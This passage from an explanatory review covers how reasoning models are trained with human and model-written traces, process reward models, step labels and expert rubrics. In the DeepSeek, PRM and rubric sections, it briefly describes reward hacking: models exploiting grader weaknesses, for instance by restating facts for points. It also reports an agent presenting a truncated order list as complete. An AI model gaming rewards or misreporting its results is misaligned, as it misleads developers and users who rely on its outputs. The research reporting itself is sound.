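Training on R1's traces gave three of the four models their highest accuracy. The researchers then asked 25 people per kind of trace to rate five examples on a five-point scale. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 for qualities such as being predictable and easy to follow. The program's traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9, though they were among the least useful for training. Readers also rated R1's traces as far more mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31.

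Nobody in this study wrote a trace by hand, so its results are not direct evidence about human writing. Length may also explain both results, because the summaries were limited to 100 words, while R1's long traces give a model more to learn from but take longer to read. Still, a vendor that asks reviewers which trace reads best may not be selecting the traces that are best for training.

### DeepSeek's and OpenAI's reasons

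In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek objects that human responses often leave out reflection and verification, which is a concern about their content as well as their style. Microsoft began reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 without reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Nvidia's results suggest that missing reflection is only part of the problem. From version 2 onwards, the volunteers' solutions included obstacles and changes of approach, but the model trained on them did no better. Du and colleagues also had a model insert self-checks and examples into thousands of ordinary machine-written solutions. Accuracy stayed between 11% and 12%, and they judged the added reflection superficial. The model being trained may need examples in which checking changes the steps that follow.

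OpenAI researchers have described a similar experience with o1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that the obvious idea is "to have humans write out their thought process and train on that". OpenAI then saw that a model could do even better if RL trained it to generate and refine its own chain of thought. Interconnects attributes the remark to a blog post, whereas *ChatGPT o1*, the transcript of a commentator's video, says a video on OpenAI's YouTube channel revealed that the company had not trained o1 on human-annotated reasoning.

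The remark comes without figures. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that o1 learned through RL to correct its mistakes and try different approaches, but does not compare this with training on human traces. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls that a newly trained model beat all of the team's earlier systems at mathematics. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and that it should take a step back, which Lightman had long waited to see a language model do. The account supports the claim that RL can produce backtracking, but does not show how well a large, carefully made set of human traces would have worked.

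Cost also favors training on model-generated traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces as particularly practical for smaller models, because many usable traces already exist. A developer with access to them has little reason to pay people to write traces that produce worse results.

### Limits of the comparisons

Most of these experiments are small. Fifty traces may be enough to bring out an ability that a base model already has, which is how Du and colleagues interpret the QwQ result, but too few to teach a new way of thinking when several people write them in different styles. A developer could buy thousands of traces and require one style. The Nvidia team is still optimistic that carefully curated human traces could work, and has released all four versions for others to improve.

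Results at one model size also may not hold at another. When Du and colleagues repeated the QwQ experiment with 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, neither showed the improvement. Chandra and colleagues tested no model larger than 9B and say that larger models may behave differently. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, is far larger, at 671 billion parameters.

*Shape of Thought* also uses a rather particular kind of human text. Freelancers wrote GSM8K's short solutions to school problems, and the MATH solutions are finished write-ups. Neither resembles the recorded speech or search notes that psychologists and the journey-learning team collected. The Nvidia volunteers came closer, but they too wrote their accounts instead of recording their thoughts as they worked.

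The models' earlier training may also give machine text an advantage. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic data to V3's base training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also says that the base model had seen a large amount of reasoning in mathematical and programming text, which helped it produce plausible attempts for RL to improve. Qwen and Gemma may well have learned from similar pages. If so, part of what a base model "would write" is already model-written reasoning, and training on QwQ's traces may have brought back something the models had already learned. The reasoning in V3's training text also weakens the idea that R1-Zero learned to reason without people, since people presumably wrote much of the mathematical text.

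Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where problems vary widely and each may need a different idea. Professional work is often more repetitive.

### A financial task where human traces helped

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) studied one such task, in which a model must decide whether two numbers from a company's documents represent the same fact. For example, BHP's 2024 annual report gives 1,257,674 treasury shares in a table and again in a paragraph. An analyst follows the same steps for every pair, finding both numbers, working out what each refers to, matching names and dates such as "FY2024" and "June 2024", and then deciding.

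Eight professional annotators wrote traces for 10,000 pairs from Chinese annual reports, and two financial experts checked them. Another 100,000 pairs had only a yes-or-no answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on annual reports and on prospectuses for companies about to sell shares.

With RL alone, the model averaged 88.1% accuracy. SFT on the human traces before RL raised accuracy to 90.3%. It also raised the F1 score, which falls when a model misses true matches or reports false ones, from 74.3 to 78.4. SFT without RL reached only 79.2% accuracy, so the human traces were useful mainly as preparation for RL.

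The model needed far fewer traces than the annotators had written. Accuracy after RL was 89.8% with 1,000 traces instead of 10,000, and 90.0% when the researchers also replaced a quarter of the 1,000 with incorrect traces that followed the same steps. They conclude that the model had mainly learned the procedure, and that RL then supplied the detail.

Human traces also beat distillation here. On annual reports, 1,000 human traces followed by RL gave 91.8%, while the same number of traces from Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, gave 90.4%. On sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, human traces gave 87.9% and distilled ones gave 85.7%. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the length and noise of the large model's raw reasoning.

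They then gave the large model a description of the steps and two human-written examples, and asked it to write new traces. These worked as well as the human-written traces or slightly better, with 92.2% on annual reports and 88.2% on transactions. So the human contribution that mattered was a good description of the procedure and a couple of examples. Producing those still takes expertise, but it is much less paid work for experts than writing all the traces.

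### Letting the model expand an expert's solution

Mendes and colleagues looked for a way to use expert solutions in mathematics, where no single procedure covers every problem. They collected 417 past competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and took the human solutions from a community website. After direct SFT on these solutions, the model did well on the training problems but worse than before on new ones. Training the model on justifications it had written itself, given only the final answers, also lowered its performance.

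Their method, DAIL, has two stages:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads the expert's solution and writes a longer one in its own style, filling in the missing steps. With a reasoning model, the version that has not seen the solution proposes each token, and the frozen copy replaces only those it finds too improbable.
2. In training, the model's token probabilities move towards those of the copy that saw the whole solution, and away from those of a copy that saw only a list of intermediate results.

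The second stage discourages the model from jumping to the next result without deriving it, which can happen when a model already knows the solution. Journey learning has the same problem. Mendes and colleagues found that reasoning models that already knew the solution mentioned it and corrected themselves less often. The second stage moves the model away from a copy that sees only intermediate results, because that copy is especially prone to such jumps.

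DAIL made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models up to 31% more likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. RL on the same hard problems made Qwen2.5 less likely to find a solution in many attempts. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. These models matched the originals while using about half as many tokens, probably because expert solutions are direct.

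Training mostly improves a model's chance of finding a correct answer over many attempts. On a test of graduate-level science questions, a Qwen3 model scored 55.1% on single attempts with the longest token limit before training on the proofs, and 54.7% after. Over 128 attempts, its score rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. This gain is most useful when there is a way to pick out the correct attempt.

Together with the paraphrasing test, this suggests that a human solution can contain useful ideas in a form that is bad for direct imitation. Mendes and colleagues say expert solutions to very hard problems may cost more than $1,000 each, so a method that needs only a few hundred solutions could make them worth buying.

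### Fields without checkable answers

The strongest reason to keep buying expert solutions is that some fields can't meet the requirements of other methods. RL needs a way to score attempts, and no simple program can check whether a proof is sound or a legal argument is persuasive. Distillation needs a model that already does the work well. Training on expert demonstrations needs neither, and DAIL trained a model on Chen's proofs without a grader. However, the main tests afterwards used problems with checkable answers, so they show that training on proofs can improve problem-solving but don't show whether the models wrote better proofs.

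*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also trains models to reason from expert demonstrations without a task-specific checker, and presents this as a way to train models in fields where automatic checking is unavailable. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) needs no expert-written reasoning. The model receives a question and a reference answer, writes its own reasoning, and gets a reward when that reasoning makes the reference answer more probable. This method beat SFT baselines. Someone still has to supply a good answer, though, and in medicine or law that may take most of the expert's time anyway. The method also rewards any reasoning that makes the answer more probable, even if a doctor or lawyer would justify the answer differently.

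## How do people check and label the individual steps of a solution?

Training on final answers rewards any solution that ends correctly, even if some of its steps are wrong. Step labels allow training to reward correct steps as well, and researchers have tried getting these labels from people, other models and software.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Ordinary written reasoning can't be checked automatically, so it is hard to measure how often a right answer follows from faulty steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities every step needs, so software can check a model's reasoning trace line by line.

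Small language models with 124 million parameters, trained only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, gave an invalid trace for 0.5% of their correct answers at 15 operations. On problems longer than those in training, the share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct form and arithmetic, and almost all of these used the wrong quantity in a step. In one of the paper's problems, for instance, a manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and both numbers are 21. A trace that added up the animal's organs using the number of manatees instead of glands would still get the right total.

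A model is more likely to reach the right answer by luck in iGSM than in most mathematics, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues also say that their results do not carry over directly to the largest models.

Ordinary solutions can also reach the right final answer through faulty steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found faulty steps in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the increase with difficulty suggests that a right final answer is the weakest evidence of sound steps on hard problems, which developers now care about most.

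### DeepMind's comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

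Both kinds of feedback led to similar error rates on final answers. A model that imitated GSM8K's human solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and one that learned from final answers got 23.5% wrong. The reasoning differed more. The best system that had learned only from final answers made a mistake in 12.4% of the solutions where it reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best system that used step labels in RL.

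Step labels account for only part of this. The system with 3.8% was also trained to imitate the human solutions. Among systems trained to do so without any RL, one that chose its answers with a PRM made mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer, and one that used a reward model trained on final answers made them in 4.4%. The annotators disagreed too much for that difference to be meaningful. Imitating the human solutions seems to have prevented most of the faulty reasoning, a benefit that tests of accuracy alone would not show.

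### How OpenAI made PRM800K

OpenAI then tried step labels on harder problems, and with about eighty times as many of them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe the process. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems with one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and brings the solution closer. A neutral step is also correct and easy to verify, but makes no progress. Anything else is negative. Applied to a bad solution of the pencil problem, the labels would look like this:

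| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 3 packs of 12 pencils make 36 pencils. | positive |
| 36 is an even number. | neutral |
| A quarter of 36 is 12, so her brother gets 12. | negative |
| That leaves 36 − 12 = 24. | none |

The last step has no label because labelling stopped at the first step marked negative. Its subtraction is right but starts from a wrong number, so labellers could reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. Stopping early also saved money, since anyone who judges a whole solution without relying on its final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

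OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI did not show its labellers a reference solution, because that might have biased them towards one method.

In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often stalled on steps that were sensible but made no progress. In the second phase, labellers judged complete solutions.

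OpenAI chose these solutions carefully, because a PRM learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, and the best PRM so far ranked them. Labellers received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, and the labeller had to find it. After each round, OpenAI trained a new PRM on all the labels collected up to that point. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

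In a simulation with smaller models, selecting convincing wrong solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as selecting solutions at random. Retraining the model that did the selecting, as OpenAI had done between the real rounds of labelling, was unstable in the simulation and brought no further gain.

Before the second phase, every labeller had to answer 30 questions that the researchers had already labelled, and OpenAI admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It also mixed 10 to 20 such problems into each round and removed labellers whose work had become too poor. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) concludes from the 75% threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may contain errors. But 75% was the minimum score for entry, not a measured accuracy rate, and labellers who passed may have done much better.

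OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After excluding quality checks and steps that labellers could not complete, it had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The paper thanks the team at Scale, the vendor, and "the many data-labelers who created PRM800K".

### From step labels to a score

A PRM scores a step by taking in the problem and the solution up to the end of that step, then predicting the label. OpenAI trained its PRM much as in SFT on traces, except that it predicted only the label token. As in SFT, the loss is largest where the PRM gave the labeller's choice a low probability.

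To compare whole solutions, OpenAI needed one number for each. It treated neutral steps as positive and multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were correct. For a solution with four steps scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36

Multiplying the step scores makes sense because the labels stop at the first error. The process reward model (PRM) therefore learns to estimate the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were acceptable, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is correct.

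The alternative is to take the lowest score, here 0.40, on the view that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Unlike the minimum, the product penalises length. A solution with thirty steps scored 0.97 each has a minimum of 0.97 but a product of only 0.40, hardly better than that of the four-step solution with one very doubtful step. In OpenAI's tests, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, so the choice made little difference.

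### Results against answer-only training

For this test, the generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each method selected one solution per problem. The conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model trained only on final answers selected a correct solution for 72.4% of the problems, and majority voting did so for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

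However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the answer-only model from about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM instead of people to label them. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. This supports step labels in general, but the fairer comparison didn't test labels made by people.

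Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns very little from the label "wrong", while a step label marks where the error is. They think DeepMind saw no such gain in final answers because it had far fewer labels.

The PRM still missed subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

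OpenAI used the PRM only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the generator, so it did not test whether step scores also work as rewards in RL.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Labels on this scale are expensive, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the method of Math-Shepherd, an early and influential example. A model reads a solution up to a given step and continues it N times. The label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

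label = continuations that reach the known answer ÷ N

Suppose N is 8. After "A quarter of 36 is 9", all eight continuations might end in 25, which gives a label of 1. After "A quarter of 36 is 12", most would end in 22, but one might correct the mistake and reach 25, which gives a label of 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13. Some developers instead use a yes-or-no label that counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds, so they would label this false step correct.

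Conversely, a correct step in a very hard problem gets a label of 0 if the model never reaches the right answer from there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the method estimates the chance of future success, not whether the current step is correct.

### Automatic and human labels compared

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test how well a model finds the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems. The annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed an exam, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly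 for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Zhang and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, trained PRMs on labels from different sources. The ProcessBench score in the table combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, and is low if either accuracy is low. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM is used to choose one of eight solutions, and the score is the percentage of chosen solutions with the right final answer.

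| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Repeated attempts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Repeated attempts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, though it had the least training data. Its advantage came from harder problems. On GSM8K it scored 68.2, below the 74.0 of the PRM trained on Qwen's automatic labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored 44.3 and the other PRM scored 19.8. Even so, it located the error in only 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

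The order of the first three rows reverses in the best-of-8 test, but the differences are small, and none of the PRMs beat simple majority voting, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues also consider the test misleading because it gives full credit for a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer. A PRM that overlooks such flaws can therefore look better than it is.

A cheaper way to improve automatic labels was to keep only solutions where the judge model and the repeated attempts agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

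General models already competed strongly with specialised PRMs in 2024. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked models to find the first error, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 on ProcessBench and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Both can reason at length before answering, and QwQ is several times larger than the PRMs in the table. A developer with access to such a model has less need for human labels on ordinary competition problems.

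### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives three reasons why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs after trying them while developing R1. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is difficult to scale up. Third, a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit its weaknesses (reward hacking), and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

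Reward hacking matters much less when a PRM only chooses between finished solutions, because the model that writes them isn't trained on the PRM's scores. In RL it is, and over many attempts it can learn which steps score well. If every acceptable step earned a reward, for example, a model could collect points by restating facts, much like the solutions that got stuck in OpenAI's first phase. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using PRMs as the main source of reward for this reason.

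DeepSeek found that process reward models helped too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation, but it still considers them good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search. It says its own failure with them does not prove that the approach can't work.

### Human step labels in 2026

In recent published research, people mostly check labels or build tests, while models and software produce most of the training labels. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a process reward model for data analysis, is typical. One model labelled the steps and described the errors. Human experts checked the resulting error categories, and a second model used them as examples when assigning the final labels. In a manual check of 100 labels, 86% were right.

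*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model that reads mathematical proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This avoids the cost of experts and the mistakes of a judge model. The method requires a formal version of the reasoning, which a legal argument or a diagnosis doesn't have.

Accurate step labels remain valuable, whether people or software produce them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on inferred labels did very badly on ProcessBench, while Qwen's PRM, trained on a large set of step labels, did best. Zhang and colleagues had kept only the labels on which two automatic methods agreed, so they did not need people to write them.

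Tests still rely on people because researchers need something to compare the automatic labels with. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs in logic and science, used human annotators, who took about 10 minutes per entry in a pilot. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) found that most existing automatic scores for traces agreed only weakly with human judgements, and sometimes not at all (*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*).

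People now also check models that operate computers, though they may judge a whole run instead of each step. For *OSReward* (2026), graduate students in computer science replayed each run step by step, decided whether it had succeeded and wrote down why. Three students judged each run independently, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. None of these projects shows how many step labels large developers still buy for their own models.

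## What else do experts write to train reasoning models?

In RL, a model writes its own reasoning traces, and people supply the means of grading them. A mathematics problem may need only the correct answer, and a program may need only a set of tests. Medical advice needs a rubric, and office work may need a simulated company with an automatic grader.

Microsoft has described this material in more detail than most developers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a model that began RL without having seen any reasoning traces. At first, its only instruction to think before answering was a prompt taken from DeepSeek's work. Microsoft also tried to keep machine-written text out of the earlier training and did not distil from other companies' models. It is therefore a cleaner case than R1-Zero, whose base model had seen many answers by OpenAI's models. Later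 stages used SFT on traces from the model's own RL runs. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school students.

### Five million problems with answers

For mathematics and science, Microsoft assembled more than 5 million problems with answers, of which 58.5% are mathematics, 13.2% physics and 10.9% chemistry. They came from textbooks, academic papers, forum discussions, competition archives and vendors. The pipeline works roughly as follows:

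1. **Extraction.** Software turns scanned pages into text, discards pages without scientific content and repairs numbering that breaks across pages. A language model then marks each question and answer.
2. **Pairing.** Textbooks often print answers at the back. The pipeline finds candidate answers by their place in the book and their similarity to the question, and a language model picks the best match and checks it.
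3. **Filtering.** Classifiers remove questions that have no checkable answer, contain personal information or give their own answer away.
4. **Conversion.** A model rewrites multiple-choice questions, which are easy to guess, and proofs, which are hard to check, as questions with a definite answer. It does this three times, and the pipeline drops the problem if the results don't agree.
5. **Difficulty rating.** Four models of different ability each try the problem several times, and their success rates determine its difficulty.
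6. **Blind comparison.** The pipeline looks for wrong reference answers among the problems that the strongest model rarely gets right.

A third of the problems in the set began as proofs and were converted into questions. "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" might become "What do the first n odd numbers add up to?" Training can then reward the answer n², but it no longer checks whether the model can prove the result.

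The blind comparison is needed because a low success rate can mean either that the problem is very hard or that the reference answer is wrong, which happens even in questions that experts write. Microsoft takes the answer the strongest model gives most often and shows it to a judge model next to the reference answer, in random order. The pipeline drops the problem if the judge prefers the model's answer, and keeps it as a hard one if the judge prefers the reference answer. If a textbook misprinted the answer to the pencil problem as 24, the model would keep answering 25, the judge would prefer 25, and the pipeline would drop the problem. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the model, the pipeline will drop a correct problem, probably one of the hard ones that are most useful for training. Microsoft gives no error rate for this step.

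A problem's difficulty also matters during training. Microsoft's method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. The model therefore makes 16 attempts first and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. A problem stays in the training batch if its final success rate is between 10% and 80%.

Microsoft had to collect competitive programming problems separately, because books and papers rarely include thorough tests. It gathered 160,000 problems from selected sources and vendors and verified that known solutions passed every test. The problems also have limits on running time and memory.

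People presumably wrote most of these problems, but many were textbook authors or competition organisers who wrote them long before anyone wanted to train a model on them. Microsoft breaks down its science set by subject and format but not by source, so the share that vendors supplied is unknown.

### From rubric to reward

RL needs a single number for each answer, so the grader has to combine its verdicts on the separate criteria. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give a common formula for the score s of an answer:

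s = Σₖ wₖvₖ ÷ Σₖ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Penalties have negative weights and count only in the numerator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1.

Imagine a person who writes that they have had pressure in their chest for twenty minutes. A physician might write this rubric:

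| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | 5 | yes |
| Explains why the symptoms are urgent | 3 | yes |
| Says what to do while waiting | 2 | no |
| Suggests driving to hospital as an alternative | −4 | yes |

The answer scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Without the suggestion about driving, it would score 0.8.

The effect of a 0.4 score on training depends on how the model's other attempts score. If three other answers score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the average of all four is 0.4. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the two worst less likely, but does not directly raise or lower the likelihood of the answer that scored 0.4.

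Small changes in how a rubric's points are added up can change which answers are rewarded. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words its penalties positively, so that an answer earns points for avoiding a mistake. In the chest-pain example, "does not suggest driving" would be worth +4, and the same answer would score 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. But an empty reply would also get 4 of the 14 points, since it makes no mistakes. Surge AI sometimes adds a bonus for meeting every criterion. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a version in which an answer earns 0.6 for meeting nine of ten criteria and 1 for meeting all ten, so training strongly rewards meeting the last one.

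### Physicians' rubrics in training

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how models respond in health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines instead.

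Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used HealthBench to compare ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They trained it on about 3,500 of HealthBench's conversations and tested it on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
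| RL with model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| RL with physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating expert answers gave the worst result, which agrees with the experiments on human-written mathematics. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on its own expert rubrics, which may help explain the result. Physicians may notice more when they list what an answer needs than they include when they write one. However, the comparison somewhat favours rubrics, because the test itself consists of rubrics for the same kind of conversation.

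Rubrics written by physicians worked no better than rubrics written by a model that was given a reference answer. Without the reference answer, the model's rubrics were less useful. Experts can therefore contribute their knowledge to training by writing one good answer, which takes less work than also writing a rubric.

The weights seem to matter less than the criteria. In a separate test with model-written rubrics, rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics and 34.9% for rubrics with only the essential criteria. In the rubric-based runs in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points.

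### How experts write and test a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI's experts work. One expert writes a request and a reference response, then a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

Before writing any criteria, a rubric's author reads several models' responses and restates what the user wants. For example, someone who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish does not need a list of beginner's vocabulary. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward such a list, and RL would then teach the model to produce more of them.

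The author also tests each criterion on the judge model, which will do the grading. They grade the reference response by hand and compare their verdict with the judge's. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's does too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to specify repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables. Ambiguities like this make reward hacking more likely.

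Surge trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these requests. The share of criteria it met on unseen requests rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its score on MultiChallenge, an outside test of longer conversations, rose by 10.1 points. These are substantial gains from a small dataset, but Surge sells this kind of data and did not report a comparison with model-written rubrics.

### Can models write rubrics themselves?

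*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already recorded a preference. Annotators wrote a short yes-or-no checklist for each request without seeing the responses. Judge models then had to pick the response that people preferred, using no rubric, their own rubric or the human one.

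| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required the response to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% however many rubrics it wrote, but reached 75.4% with two items from each human rubric.

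The size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' choice of difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains how a judge could do worse than chance. Models have since improved. The experiment also measures how well a judge chooses between two responses, while RL averages over many attempts and may tolerate a less accurate rubric.

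Rubricon is a more careful procedure meant to narrow the gap. A model drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for missing requirements, partly by writing bad responses that the rubric would wrongly accept, and removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one.

Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics and expert-written ones to rank the same eight models' responses. Agreement between the rankings was still rather low, averaging 0.43 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, against 0.39 for the next-best automatic method. The rubrics worked well in training, however. Training Qwen3.5-9B with them on 1,204 HealthBench conversations raised its score on 500 others, graded by the physicians' criteria, by 20.5% relative to its starting score. Its final score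 was 4.5% higher than with rubrics from the next-best automatic method. The study did not train a model on the physicians' own rubrics for comparison.

The Rubricon team recommends always having experts review the generated rubrics. The team works for Handshake AI, which sells expert work, so the advice suits the company's business. But it also fits the evidence from RubricBench, where the models' most serious failures were omitted requirements. A physician can probably spot a missing warning about chest pain much faster than they can write eleven criteria.

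### Building a workplace for a model

A rubric is enough for a written answer, but an agent that issues refunds or edits spreadsheets also needs an environment to practise in. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL environment built by Surge AI, in which the agent works in customer support at a fictional online shop for computer parts.

The shop contains more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties and company policies, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. Every attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a mistaken refund in one does not affect the next. The designers included flaws found in real records, such as conflicting timestamps and missing entries. One search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product,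 it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

Experts then write tasks for this shop, such as deciding whether a customer can get a refund given the purchase date, the return period and the condition of the product. Each task has a rubric of factual criteria that a judge model can check. In a question about a custom-built computer, for example, the agent might have to notice that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria the agent meets.

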